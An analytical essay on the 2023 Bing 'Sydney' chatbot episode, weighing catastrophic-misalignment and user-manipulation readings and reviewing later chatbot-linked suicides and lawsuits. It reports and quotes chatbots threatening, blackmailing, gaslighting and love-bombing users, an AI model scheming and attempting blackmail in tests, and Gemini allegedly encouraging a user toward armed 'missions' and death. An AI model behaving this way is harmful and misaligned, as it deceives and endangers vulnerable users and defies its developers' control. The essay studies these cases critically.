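The article accepts that Bing did things its designers didn't want, but argues that misalignment ends in catastrophe only if a system aims at those things, meaning that it has something like a coherent goal and makes plans to reach it. According to the instrumental convergence argument, such a system would have reasons to protect itself and gain power, because both help with almost any goal. Bing probably had no goals of that kind, since poor training explained its behaviour better. The training data might have been too scarce or too low in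 quality, or Microsoft might have used a worse version of the training method. In a footnote, the author admits being unsure what it means for a system to have goals, and counts this vagueness as a reason to doubt the instrumental convergence argument as well.

The 80,000 Hours article concludes that Bing "isn't a misalignment failure", which seems to contradict Hubinger's title. Much of the disagreement is about what "misaligned" means. Hubinger applied the word to any behaviour that the makers didn't want, while 80,000 Hours reserved it for a system that pursues the wrong goal. They differ more substantially over whether unwanted behaviour like Bing's is an early stage of pursuing the wrong goal, which Bing's transcripts can't settle.

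80,000 Hours also doubted that Microsoft's carelessness predicted how companies would handle really dangerous systems. It compared the launch to that of *Assassin's Creed Unity*, a 2014 video game notorious for its bugs, and guessed that companies would have stronger incentives to be careful as the stakes rose. It did think Bing showed that the AI race was heating up and that companies might release products before they were ready. It thought this would matter most if someone built a dangerous system without realising it, which it considered unlikely.

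The argument from incentives is weaker than it looks. A company will take more care with a dangerous system only if it knows the system is dangerous, and Microsoft's tests had missed much of Sydney's behaviour. Scott had said that such behaviour would be impossible to discover in the lab. Still, 80,000 Hours is right that a lethal system would get more scrutiny than an embarrassing chatbot, and Microsoft's conduct in February 2023 does not show how every company will treat every later model.

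### Sydney in the later debate

Sydney still features in arguments that AI could cause human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and their online supplement *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* cites Sydney's declaration of love, its argument about the date and its threat to kill Lazar. It also cites more recent cases, such as an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 that schemed and attempted blackmail in tests. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that AI systems have strange drives that match what people want only under typical conditions.

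Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the listed behaviours were rare and "distinctly human, not alien". They have an interest in the answer because they run Mechanize, a company that hopes eventually to automate all valuable work. But Sydney's jealousy, sulking and offer of an apology button were recognisably human, which supports their second claim.

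This is a good objection to Leahy's picture of an alien behind a mask. It is a much weaker objection to Russell's argument, which starts from the premise that models copy human goals. He warned that a machine with personal goals would be a problem whether it wanted a spouse or wealth and power. A very capable system with human ambitions and resentments would be frightening even if it were not alien.

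Barnett and colleagues also argued that AI becomes safer the way cars and planes did, as companies release a product, see what goes wrong and fix it. They credited this process with making OpenAI's models much easier to control. Sydney fits the pattern, since Microsoft restricted it ten days after the launch and nobody died. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the method fails once a system is powerful enough to resist correction, because people won't get a second try. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which systems can resist some control but can't take over, which would leave time to learn. Whether the method keeps working depends largely on whether that period happens and whether its failures are as easy to see as Sydney's.

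Karnofsky expected Bing to act less weird over time and warned that the improvement might give "false reassurance". A 2020 research agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, had argued more generally that solutions that carry over to more powerful systems would help with existential safety, while techniques that work only on present ones could give a false sense of security. Microsoft's first remedy, ending conversations after five turns, looks like the second kind, because it keeps users from seeing how the model would behave in longer conversations but doesn't change the model itself.

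Restricting Bing did not get rid of Sydney. In *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, Milička and Bednářová (2026) describe how writings by and about the persona spread into the training data of later models, which can now imitate it. They collected texts from models given Bing's original instructions and from models told only "You are Sydney". A model that plays Sydney on request is not malfunctioning, so this is no evidence that newer systems will threaten people unprompted. But an accident in one company's product did become training material for other companies' models.

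### Whether both readings can be right

The two readings can't both be the main lesson of the episode, but the facts behind them are compatible. A chatbot can manipulate lonely people today, and its successor can still become dangerous to everyone later. Roose feared both that chatbots would persuade people to do harm and that they might eventually do harm on their own.

Warnings of catastrophe also involve manipulation. A system without a body would need to get people to do things for it, and TIME listed this kind of social engineering among the abilities that experts feared. Russell warned in his testimony that millions of people had come to rely on language models as their main emotional contact, and gave Replika as the example. He also imagined chatbots slowly making the public more hostile to China until nuclear war became more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential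 Risk Factor* (2022) defends the more general idea that the social and political harms of present AI can make other existential risks worse.

Catastrophic harms and other harms also share causes, chiefly hurried releases and models that nobody understands well. Russell proposed that regulators withdraw any system that behaves unacceptably, for example by defaming real people or breaking into other computers. He expected such rules to push developers into research on making AI predictable, which would later help control much stronger systems. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) goes further and argues that the field shouldn't draw a sharp boundary between catastrophic harms and other harms.

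Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found the same overlap in research methods. People who work on AI ethics ask for transparency and accountability, while people who work on AI safety study interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model) and scalable oversight (supervising systems too complex for a person to check directly). These problems are closely related, and both groups broadly supported the 2023 call for a pause in AI development. But in a network of authors drawn from 6,442 conference papers, 83% of collaborations stayed within one group. The division may be less stark than that suggests, since about half of the researchers with two or more papers were classed as mixed in the same data. The lack of collaboration also doesn't show that the two groups' conclusions are incompatible.

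Klein's worry about advertising shows the limit of this common ground. Sydney embarrassed Microsoft, so the company had a strong reason to fix it. But a chatbot that skilfully talked users into buying an advertiser's products would be doing what its maker intended. Research that makes models obey their developers more reliably would have prevented Sydney's threats, but it would also make Klein's imagined chatbot more effective.

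### Where the readings conflict

One source of conflict is which remedies should come first. Véliz wanted companies to remove emojis and emotional language from chatbots that inform people. For someone who accepts Leahy's picture, a flat, impersonal manner is just a different mask, and its calm might persuade people that the deeper problem is gone. Russell's list ran from rules for present harms to a mandatory off-switch and computer chips that will not run software without proof of its safety. A lonely teenager would gain something from his rule that people must always know whether they are talking to a machine, but would wait a long time for any benefit from the chips. Money and political attention are limited, so even people who accept every item on such a list have to set priorities.

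The readings also differ over who is in danger, and therefore over what counts as evidence. The critics of manipulation were thinking of people who use chatbots, and several were thinking particularly of the vulnerable. In the catastrophe reading, everyone is at risk, including people who have never used a chatbot. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss users whom chatbots have driven into psychosis, but say that the vulnerability of those users "isn't relevant" to their reason for raising it. They care that ChatGPT did something its makers had not intended, even though it could say, when asked, that such behaviour was harmful. In the manipulation reading, what matters is the harm to the user, whether or not the company intended the behaviour. The argument about the *Avatar* film is therefore fairly good evidence of misalignment but poor evidence of harm, because the user came away with only a funny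 screenshot. A companion chatbot that worked exactly as its maker designed it, but left a lonely user worse off, would be better evidence of harm than of misalignment.

Finally, they tend to blame different parties. In 2023, Edwards complained about whoever gave people the impression that Bing had emotions, and Klein complained about companies that sell influence. Leahy talked about a system with "inscrutable motives" that was failing in ways nobody understood, though he also blamed the race between companies. Roytburg and Miller see the same split in research, where safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers look for its cause in the institutions that build and use the system. Both kinds of explanation can apply, since a model can produce a threat that nobody wrote and its maker can still be responsible for releasing the model. Under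 Russell's sensible proposal, the regulator would judge the system by its behaviour, take it off the market if it failed, and perhaps fine the company.

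## What the transcripts show about manipulation

A few weeks after his article appeared, Roose complained of the chatbot's "very manipulative language" about love in a podcast interview, which the Next Big Idea Club published in edited form. Most people who read the transcript would probably agree, but Sydney's conduct counts as manipulation under some definitions and not under others. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and researchers who define it for AI systems often include conditions that nobody can check by reading the transcript.

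### What counts as manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, begins with ten everyday tactics, including charm, guilt trips, nagging, gaslighting and threatening to withdraw a friendship. Noggle then sorts theories of manipulation into rough families. Some philosophers think manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. Others call it trickery that leaves someone with a false belief, an unsuitable emotion or a bad reason for acting. Still others call it pressure that makes refusal unpleasant but falls short of coercion.

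Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum gave an influential version of the idea that manipulation gets around reasoning. They wrote in 2019 that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. Noggle's entry raises the problem that people commonly call guilt trips and nagging manipulative, even though both are hard to miss.

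For AI systems, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, proposed four criteria. They were interested in systems that manipulate people although no designer meant them to, so their criteria suit Sydney well:

- **Incentive:** influencing people would have increased the system's reward, or reduced its error, during training.
- **Intent:** one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This doesn't require consciousness.
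- **Covertness:** the person is unaware, to some degree, of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- **Harm:** on one definition that they discuss, an action harms people if they would have been better off overall without it.

Carroll and colleagues found problems with all four of these and did not combine them into a single definition, but they thought covertness was probably necessary.

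### Roose's conversation, step by step

The early replies in Roose's transcript are bland. When he brought up the shadow self, the chatbot answered that it was "just a chat mode" and probably had nothing to repress. He asked it to try anyway, and it listed forbidden wishes after warning him that "this is not the real me".

The first accusation of manipulation in the transcript is against Roose. He had praised the chatbot for being "honest and vulnerable" and told it to keep going. When it later asked to change the subject, he urged it "as a friend" to continue. It called him "pushy or manipulative" and told him to stop pretending to be its friend. He apologised for perhaps being too forward and asked, "can we be friends?" It agreed. It then invented engineers who had trained it but wouldn't tell it their real names. Roose said this wasn't fair and asked how it felt, and it soon complained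 that its makers didn't "love me enough". By then the two had quarrelled, made up and sided against its makers, so the conversation already resembled the start of a love story.

Next, the chatbot ended a reply about hacking by asking whether Roose believed, trusted and liked it, and he answered, "i trust you and i like you!" It called him one of its favourite users and offered to ask him a question, tell him a secret or give him a hug. He chose the secret and suggested "something you've never told anyone". After a long build-up that included "Please don't leave me", the chatbot said it was really Sydney and told him, "I'm in love with you." The chatbot offered the secret and supplied its content, and Roose encouraged it at each step.

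Roose asked the chatbot why it loved him. It said he was "the first person who ever talked to me", which was false, as he pointed out. He also said he suspected it of "love-bombing", which usually means showering people with affection to gain control over them, and asked whether it had an ulterior motive. The chatbot replied that it had no "motive but love".

During the rest of the conversation, Roose tried five times to change the subject. He asked about Bing's new responsibilities, asked for any other topic because he was getting uncomfortable, and then tried films, programming languages and garden rakes. The first four times, Bing's next reply returned to love. For example, it listed some programming languages and then said it regretted not knowing "the language of love". When Roose mentioned that he was married, Bing told him "you don't love your spouse". He said that they had just had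 a lovely Valentine's Day dinner, and Bing called it boring. When he promised that he wasn't in love with Bing, it answered, "I promise you, you are in love with me!"

The exchange about rakes is the best-known detail, and Roose's article makes it look more damning than the transcript supports. Roose wrote that the chatbot gave its advice on rakes but "still wouldn't drop its previous quest". In the transcript, the advice ends with an ordinary offer to answer questions. Roose thanked the chatbot by the name Sydney, and it asked whether he wanted to talk about something else. He more or less invited its declaration of love by replying, "no, but i get the feeling you do", and only then did it say that it wanted "to love you and be loved by you".

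That last message closes with "Do you believe me? Do you trust me? Do you like me?" The same three questions end sixteen of the chatbot's messages. The chatbot had been ending messages with runs of similar questions ever since the talk of a shadow self, and in one run it asked whether Roose understood, agreed with and liked safety overrides. The model was therefore probably repeating a pattern in its own earlier replies, though the questions look like a deliberate campaign for Roose's trust. A verbal habit can still affect a reader, and Roose told the chatbot he trusted it in reply to the first of these sixteen messages.

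### The four criteria applied

Covertness is the easiest criterion to judge, because Sydney hid almost nothing. It repeatedly said what it wanted, and Roose named the tactic while it was happening. On the hidden-influence view, this was not manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) supports the same conclusion, because it defines AI manipulation as covertly steering users towards an objective that is hidden from them. Roose didn't know how the model chose its words, and Carroll and colleagues consider ignorance of a system's workings as a possible kind of covertness, but by that standard nearly every conversation with a chatbot is covert.

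This result probably counts against the definitions. Carroll and colleagues reason that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Roose knew about the influence and didn't accept it, yet nobody coerced him, since he could have closed the browser window at any time. The ordinary word for what happened is nagging, which their scheme doesn't include. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, made a similar complaint, using guilt trips as their example. They still thought covertness was a useful proxy for manipulation, as long as people watch for cases where it misleads.

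Sydney fits the other philosophical accounts much better. If manipulation is trickery, the transcript contains plenty of it. Sydney falsely claimed that nobody else had ever talked to it, made assertions about a marriage it knew nothing about, and tried to convince the user that he had been bored at a dinner he enjoyed. If manipulation is pressure, Sydney's pleas and constant returns to the subject of love qualify.

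The harm to Roose was small. He had trouble sleeping and felt deeply unsettled, but he might not have been better off overall without the conversation, because it gave him a front-page story. He also seems to have thought for himself throughout, arguing with almost everything the chatbot told him about his marriage. That matters because some philosophers would say that interfering with people's ability to think for themselves is bad even if they benefit overall.

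Nobody outside the companies can say whether Sydney had an incentive to manipulate users, because that depends on its training. Carroll and colleagues argue that a model trained on human feedback probably has an incentive to win its reviewers' approval by any available means, and they mention emojis as one way to play on emotions. If Microsoft skipped that training, as Willison and Gwern guessed, Sydney lacked this incentive. Even proof of an incentive would not show that Sydney manipulated anyone, since a system may have an incentive and never act on it.

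We can't determine intent either, though the transcript contains some evidence against it. One test that Carroll and colleagues discuss is whether a system adapts its behaviour to keep its influence over someone. Sydney adapted very little. When told that Roose was uncomfortable, it apologised and, in the same message, said it wanted to "do love with you". It often replied by reversing his sentence. Someone planning to win his affection would surely have tried something else by the third refusal, although people do persist with hopeless tactics. Stricter tests depend on what the system foresaw, which we can't learn from a transcript.

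Manipulation may not require much intent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to aim at getting someone to do what you want while being reckless about the means. But this still requires an aim, which Sydney may not have had. The encyclopedia also discusses calling a system manipulative because its designer took too little care to prevent manipulation. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) similarly argues that a designer's intention can count as the system's, and considers whether foreseeable harm could be enough, as it is in negligence.

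The fairest description is that Sydney used manipulative tactics on Roose, openly and badly. Calling it a manipulator implies something about its aims that the transcript doesn't support.

### Threats and sulking

The threats to von Hagen and Lazar worked differently. Carroll and colleagues follow a definition of coercion as leaving someone with only one acceptable choice. The victim can still reason well, and gives in for that reason. The chatbot's warning that it would report von Hagen to the authorities if he tried again has this form, since it sets a condition and a penalty. Its message to Lazar, "I can blackmail you", is better described as intimidation.

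The boundary between threats and manipulation isn't sharp. A manipulator can exploit fear, for example by exaggerating a danger until someone changes their mind. A user who believed the chatbot's empty threats would also have been deceived about its powers. But when a threat is open, people know the penalty and can weigh it. The threats add little to the manipulation reading. They are good evidence that Microsoft had released something hostile that it didn't control, which is closer to the concern of the catastrophe reading.

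Sulking falls somewhere in between. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, referred to Sydney as a girl and refused to apologise when it objected. It told him that he wasn't a good person and that it would block and report him. It also said, "I'm going to forget you, Ben." Withdrawing one's company to punish someone is close to emotional blackmail, one of the tactics Noggle lists. It didn't work on Thompson, who called the exchange "an incredible experience".

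### Was the chatbot only improvising?

The main objection to this is McGregor's comparison with improvised comedy. He argued that Roose's messages kept programming Sydney's identity and turned the character into "Sydney noir". On this view, the program was extending a scene that Roose kept making darker, rather than manipulating him.

The close reading largely supports him. Roose proposed the friendship, praised the chatbot's vulnerability, sympathised with it against its makers and asked for a secret. He admitted in his article that he had pushed it out of its comfort zone. Thompson's experience also fits, since he wrote that he had to learn how to "unlock" Sydney and that he got furthest after starting a new session and empathising with it.

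The objection that the chatbot was just playing along with Roose is weaker for the second hour. By then Roose was saying he was happily married and trying to talk about films and programming languages. A good improviser would have followed his lead, but the chatbot didn't. McGregor conceded that it kept declaring its love despite Roose's attempts to change the subject. His explanation was that such conversations are common on the internet and that the earlier messages had primed the model to get stuck in one.

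That explanation is plausible, but it no longer describes improvisation, because in that explanation the model follows the bulk of the text rather than the person it is talking to. Thompson's observation that a web search tended to turn Sydney back into plain Bing supports the explanation. Apparently the most recent answer had a lot of influence on the next one. This may be why the question about rakes got Sydney off the subject of love when Roose's other attempts had failed. The rake search added several paragraphs about handles and tines to the conversation, while a request to stop talking about love added only one line.

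Even if McGregor is right about the mechanism, he hasn't ruled out manipulation. Carroll and colleagues describe imitation as the simplest way a language model could come to manipulate people. Novels and other training texts contain manipulative characters, and the right prompt brings that behaviour out. McGregor's account is a detailed example of this. It is evidence against intent, but not against the words' possible effect on a reader. He also didn't mean to excuse anyone. His main advice was to treat a chatbot's output as intended by whichever person or company is responsible for moderating it.

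### A complaint from November 2022

The chatbot had been hostile to another user before Roose spoke to it. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user called Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named "Sidney" was misbehaving. Mollman (2023) reported in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that it became rude after Gupta compared it to the robot Sophia. When Gupta mentioned reporting it, it answered, "No one will care about you or help you. You are alone and powerless." It called Gupta "delusional or paranoid" for suggesting that screenshots might be shared.

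This is closer to what the critics feared for vulnerable users than anything Sydney wrote to Roose. Telling people that they are alone and that nobody will believe them can make them feel helpless, and a user who accepted it might well have given up complaining. Willison (2023) recognised in it the "arguing, gaslighting" of the February conversations. Those conversations hadn't happened yet, so Gupta could not have copied them and the model could not have read about them. Evidently the model could become this hostile without questions like Roose's about Jung.

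The case has several weaknesses. Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, although Gary Marcus, an AI expert who at first suspected a hoax, concluded that they were real. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*, Gupta grew more aggressive, swearing at the chatbot and threatening it. A quarrel also gives a language model a pattern to follow. Microsoft said that the Sydney it had tested in India ran on "earlier models", so Gupta and Roose may not have been talking to the same one. And the chatbot showed Gupta no affection, so the complaint isn't evidence of whether it would have declared its love to someone less encouraging than Roose.

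The complaint is more awkward for Microsoft than for McGregor, because if a company's carelessness can make its chatbot manipulative, it matters what the company could have known. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) described the exchange as part of the company's own testing. Ben Schmidt, who drew attention to the thread, remarked that the Microsoft representative who answered it had "no idea what's going on". One forum post is weak evidence of negligence, but it did warn Microsoft about the chatbot's insults, though not about its declarations of love.

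### What the record lacks

The published record contains no documented injury to a Bing user. Nine days after the launch, John Gruber wrote in *Bing, the Most Exciting Product in Tech*, on his blog Daring Fireball, that it didn't seem as if Bing's strange chats or wrong answers "have caused any harm". He began the next paragraph, "But I don't know." His doubt was reasonable, because only a limited group of testers had access, they had used the chatbot for little more than a week, and someone it had hurt might not have wanted to post the screenshots.

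There is also no representative sample of conversations. The famous ones come mostly from journalists, researchers and people who had set out to test the chatbot's limits, and they published what was strange. Thompson copied other people's prompts but never managed to reproduce their results. When he asked the chatbot about von Hagen, whom it had threatened, it called von Hagen "a friendly and intelligent person" and said his tweets weren't malicious. Microsoft published some overall figures on conversation length, but these can't show how often the chatbot pleaded, insulted or flattered. Researchers can now measure manipulation by comparing people's beliefs before and after a conversation, as *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* does, but nobody did this for Bing's testers in February 2023.

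There is no good evidence that Microsoft tuned Sydney for engagement, meaning the time users spend on a product and the messages they send. The hidden rules, which McGregor reprinted, do contain some hints. Replies were supposed to be "engaging," and the chatbot had to suggest the user's next message after every answer and could search for relevant advertisements. But a search company might want all of these for ordinary reasons, and none of them requires the chatbot to express affection. The love talk was not obviously good for engagement either. Roose told the podcast that after about an hour of it he thought, "I guess I'm not using this anymore."

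### Users who wanted Sydney back

When Microsoft shortened conversations, other users protested under the hashtag #FreeSydney, and PiunikaWeb (2023) found numerous tweets and Reddit posts supporting the campaign. *Save Sydney AI* (2023), a petition on Change.org, gathered 1,661 signatures. It called Microsoft's decision understandable, because Sydney had been "overly personable for a chat AI", but asked for a version to be preserved for the history of the internet and AI. Its supporters may have signed out of amusement or curiosity as much as attachment. Roose's podcast host also spoke of "internet trolls" who accused him of killing their girlfriend, though they may not have been serious.

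Thompson's account in Stratechery is better evidence of attachment because he explained himself at length. He spent about two hours with Sydney, found it "positively gripping", and was disappointed whenever it stopped to search the web. He didn't believe it was sentient, but he kept calling it "she" and wrote that "Sydney unleashed" was the product he wanted. Part of the appeal was the challenge. He compared the experience to a video game in which the player keeps restarting and gradually learns how to get further.

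Thompson went looking for Sydney and enjoyed what he found, so nobody had to manipulate him into any of this. But attachment matters because several of the tactics depend on it. A threat to end a friendship has no force against someone who doesn't value it, and "Please don't leave me" has little effect on a reporter collecting material. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that emotional desperation may make people especially vulnerable to this kind of pressure. Roose was a poor target because he was happily married, had tested half a dozen other chatbots and knew roughly how they worked. He wondered in the interview what would happen to someone "lonely or depressed" in his place, which can't be determined from his transcript.

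## Deaths, lawsuits and other case reports from 2023 to 2026

When Roose asked what Sydney might have done to lonely and depressed people, some of them were already spending hours with other chatbots. Over the next three years several such users died, and their families, along with regulators and state governments, blamed the companies. People who think Sydney was manipulative often cite these cases, but the quality of the evidence varies a lot. A chat log is much better evidence of what a chatbot wrote than a legal complaint, which is one side's accusation, but outsiders usually see only the excerpts that one side picked. The companies have mostly replied with short statements, and judges have decided little beyond whether a suit could go ahead.

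### Replika and the Italian order

On 2 February 2023, five days before Microsoft launched the new Bing, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that the app did not check users' ages, and said that a program meant to affect people's moods could be riskier for users who were still growing up or were emotionally fragile. Sacasas and Olson soon had similar worries about Bing. The order was based on privacy law, not on proof that Replika had injured anyone. In 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million.

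In late March Luka restored erotic conversations, but only for people who had joined before February. The users' grief in the meantime shows how much leverage a company has over people attached to its product, since Luka could change their companions overnight and change them back when it liked.

### Pierre and Eliza

In late March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported the suicide of a man in his thirties, whom it called Pierre. He had become extremely anxious about climate change and had spent six weeks talking to Eliza, a character on the companion app Chai. Eliza ran on GPT-J, an open-source language model, and shared only its name with Weizenbaum's program.

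Pierre's widow, whom the paper called Claire, shared the logs with journalists. According to press accounts, Eliza told him it felt that he loved the chatbot more than he loved his wife. The conversations turned mystical, and he offered to sacrifice himself if Eliza would look after the planet and save humanity through AI. Claire was convinced that without Eliza "he would still be here". Chai's founder acknowledged the death and said the company was working on safety.

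Gary Marcus, who had judged the "Sidney" complaint to be real, wrote a careful early analysis. Marcus, a former psychology professor at New York University, had predicted a death of this kind in 2022 and so had some reason to want his prediction confirmed, but he wrote that "causality is murky". He noted that such deaths generally have several causes and that Pierre was clearly vulnerable already. He thought the chatbot was certainly not wholly responsible but may have contributed. He based this on Claire's testimony and on the last exchange in the log, in which he thought any competent professional would have recognised the danger and urged immediate care.

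That criticism alleges incompetence, but Mieke De Ketelaere, an AI expert at Vlerick Business School who had put La Libre in touch with Claire, alleged manipulation. In *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*, an interview with Lovens (2023) for the newspaper, she called Eliza's claim to remember earlier conversations a lie because the model had no memory. Chatbots of this type would also say they were tired or had had a busy day. Developers could paste in human dialogue and choose traits for a character, such as jealous, controlling or loving, and the app charged money after a certain number of messages.

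Her details are good evidence that the makers wanted Eliza to seem human and had a commercial reason to keep people talking. But she offered little evidence beyond a developer's crude username for her further claim that somebody was "having fun with Pierre" through the chatbot. A language model playing a human character would probably claim to remember things anyway, because human characters do.

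The two diagnoses call for different fixes. If Marcus is right, a chatbot needs to recognise a crisis, or be kept away from people who may be in one. De Ketelaere also thought the conversation should have stopped as soon as suicide came up, but her complaint about false memories and invented moods would apply even to Eliza's conversations with users who were not in distress.

### Sewell Setzer

Roose reported the best-known American case in The New York Times in October 2024. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, had died by suicide that February. He had grown attached to "Dany", a Character.AI chatbot that imitated Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*.

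His parents had noticed that he was isolating himself. His grades fell, he got into trouble at school, and he lost interest in Formula 1 and in playing Fortnite with his friends. He talked to Dany for hours at night. He wrote in his journal that he liked staying in his room because he could detach from "reality", and that he felt more at peace, happier and "much more in love with her".

The journal is unusually good evidence because he wrote it before there was a lawsuit that could have influenced it. It shows that he was attached to the chatbot, Dany, and was withdrawing from other things, but not which came first. Dany may have drawn him away from his friends, or he may have been getting depressed, dropped his hobbies and turned to Dany for comfort. Both could also have happened, each making the other worse.

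Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI's maker, Character Technologies, and its backer, Google. She accused the chatbot of posing as a real person, a therapist and a romantic partner, according to The Decoder's *Google faces wrongful death suit*. Sherry Turkle and Pat Pataranutaporn of MIT objected more generally in *A 14-Year-Old Boy Killed Himself to Get Closer to a Chatbot* that a chatbot's emotion is "a performance of emotion" and that its creators encourage people to believe it can care for them. Véliz had said much the same about Bing's emojis.

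In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. The companies had argued that the American constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech. Conway said they had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech, as Brittain (2025) reported in *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide*, but she left the question open for later. She also refused to rule out Google's liability for aiding the alleged misconduct. At this stage an American judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so the ruling did not decide whether the claims were true.

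The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never answered that question. A trial might have brought out the companies' internal records on how they trained the chatbots and what they knew about heavy users, which is the kind of evidence Carroll and colleagues' incentive criterion depends on. Supporters of the manipulation reading can therefore cite a famous case, but no finding about what caused the death.

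### Jonathan Gavalas

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old who ran the daily operations of his father's debt-relief business in Florida, died by suicide on 2 October 2025. He had started using Google's Gemini that August for shopping, travel planning and writing help, Fortune (2026) reported. His father, Joel, later found chats on his son's computer that would fill about 2,000 printed pages, and sued Google in March 2026.

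Wall Street Journal reporters read transcripts as well as the complaint, and the Greek outlet To Vima republished their article. Gavalas was estranged from his wife, and early on he told Gemini he was upset about their problems. Gemini responded sympathetically, and the two then discussed whether AI could be sentient. When he tried the voice mode, which can detect emotion in a user's speech, he called it creepy and said, "You're way too real." Gemini came to call him its husband. It also suggested that federal agents were watching him and that he couldn't trust his father.

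The lawsuit alleges that Gemini then sent him on missions to get it a robot body. He told the chatbot that he had gone, armed with knives, to a storage facility near Miami's airport to intercept a truck with a humanoid robot inside. No truck came. According to the suit, after a second mission failed, Gemini persuaded him that they could be together only if he died. The transcripts show that he repeatedly said he was afraid, and worried about what his death would do to his family.

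Joel Gavalas's lawyers wrote that "this was not a malfunction", alleging that Google designed Gemini never to break character and to increase engagement "through emotional dependency". They also allege that his account set off 38 warnings for sensitive content and nobody intervened, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*. The chat logs can't prove these claims about Google's intentions and monitoring, though Google's own records might.

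Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* says that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline "many times", and adds that AI models "are not perfect". A spokesperson told TIME that the conversations were part of a long fantasy role play. The transcripts support some of this. Gemini reminded Gavalas several times that it was a language model playing a role, and it sometimes tried to end the conversation, but the story then resumed.

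According to Gizmodo's account of the complaint, Gavalas asked Gemini whether he was in a role-playing game so realistic that players wonder if it is a game. Gemini told him he was having a "dissociation response" and encouraged him to overcome it. This exchange would badly damage the role-play defence, because Gavalas and Gemini were not playing a game together if he asked whether it was a game and Gemini told him that his doubt was a symptom.

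Gavalas had no documented history of mental-health problems, yet his father's lawyers describe him as a "vulnerable user", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. Both descriptions may be fair, since a failing marriage can make someone vulnerable. But he would probably have been hard to identify beforehand, because neither an age limit nor a question about psychiatric history would have excluded him.

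The missions also bring the case closer to the catastrophe reading than anything Sydney did, because a system without a body apparently got a man to carry weapons to a place it had chosen. They don't look like a competent plan, since the truck didn't exist and the door code Gemini supplied on the second mission didn't work. Karnofsky guessed that Bing was acting out a kind of story it had seen before, and that explanation fits Gemini better than a real attempt to get a body does. Even so, anyone Gavalas had met at the storage facility would have been in real danger.

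The suit is in federal court in San Jose, where the judge set a first case conference for 2 June 2026. No ruling on its claims has been reported since.

### The states against OpenAI

By autumn 2026, OpenAI faced dozens of private lawsuits alleging that it had harmed ChatGPT users. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide in April 2025 at age 16, brought one of the best-known suits. They allege that ChatGPT feigned closeness and validated his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI responded that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it.

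On 14 October the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI too, each in their own state's courts. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others, while pretending to be compassionate and preying on the vulnerable. Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and at times discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. Levy (2026) reported both complaints for the Associated Press in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. Florida had sued in June, and its Attorney General's Office accused OpenAI of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings.

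The eight states rely mainly on consumer protection law, which New Mexico used to win $942 million from Meta. That law forbids companies to sell a dangerous product and lie about it. The cases may therefore depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about its product, as the newsletter Platformer explained in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states might win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death, so a victory would support the manipulation reading less than it might seem.

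OpenAI pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, building skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. Those numbers are reassuring about the typical teenager, but they are nearly useless for finding one like Setzer, because if one teenager in a thousand spent five hours a day with ChatGPT, the average would rise by less than 20 seconds.

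Platformer expected OpenAI to argue, as Meta had, that the people in these cases were in crisis long before they opened the app. It also noted that the states want courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. That demand belongs to the catastrophe reading, and the states make it in the same lawsuits as their complaints about a fake friend. The suits are less than two months old, and no court is known to have ruled on them.

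### How Sydney compares

The chatbots in these cases often express love for the user and hostility toward other people in the user's life. Sydney told Roose that he didn't love his wife, Eliza acted jealous of Claire, and Gemini turned Gavalas against his father. The effect of such remarks depends on the user's circumstances. Roose had just enjoyed a Valentine's dinner with his wife, while Gavalas had gone to Gemini partly because his marriage was in trouble.

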